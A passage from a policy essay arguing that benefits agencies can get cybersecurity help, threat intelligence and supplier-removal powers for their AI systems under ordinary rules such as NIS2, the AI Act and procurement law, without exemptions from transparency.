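Agencies can protect a system without screening the people who use it. NIS2 works this way because its duties fall on the agency. Critical infrastructure status is a much stronger justification for monitoring an agency's suppliers, administrators and network than for monitoring claimants.

### Help without the exemptions

Most of the advantages don't depend on the exemptions.

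| Advantage | How to get it under ordinary rules | What needs to stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency technical help | An agreement with the national cyber agency | Details of weaknesses nobody has fixed yet |
| Priority in recovery | A published order of restoration that changes as payment dates approach | Locations of backup sites |
| Threat intelligence | Briefings for a few security-cleared staff | Sources and methods |
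| Results of classified model tests | A warning that names the model and version | How the testers found the fault |
| Money | The agency's normal budget | Nothing |
| Removal of a dangerous supplier | Procurement law, with reasons and a chance to reply | Sometimes the evidence |

An agency could have everything in the first five rows and still publish its error rates, explain its decisions and assess its model's effect on people's rights. European law already comes close to this combination for central government bodies, because NIS2 and the AI Act's duties on benefits systems can both apply to the same agency.

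Supplier bans are the hard case because the government may be unable to publish its evidence, such as reports from a spy inside a foreign developer, and waiting for a full hearing could leave a compromised model in use. It can still suspend the model first and let a court examine the secret evidence soon afterwards. The Anthropic dispute suggests that officials should also identify the systems at risk, record why a milder measure would not work, and confine the ban to those systems. Section 3252 already requires written findings that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. The documents behind the designation did not discuss which milder measures the department had considered.

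For a benefits agency, a milder measure might be to stop a suspect model from approving claims but let it keep sorting the post. An order to remove the model completely should give the agency enough time to switch to the fallback, unless the model is already doing more harm than a gap in the service would.
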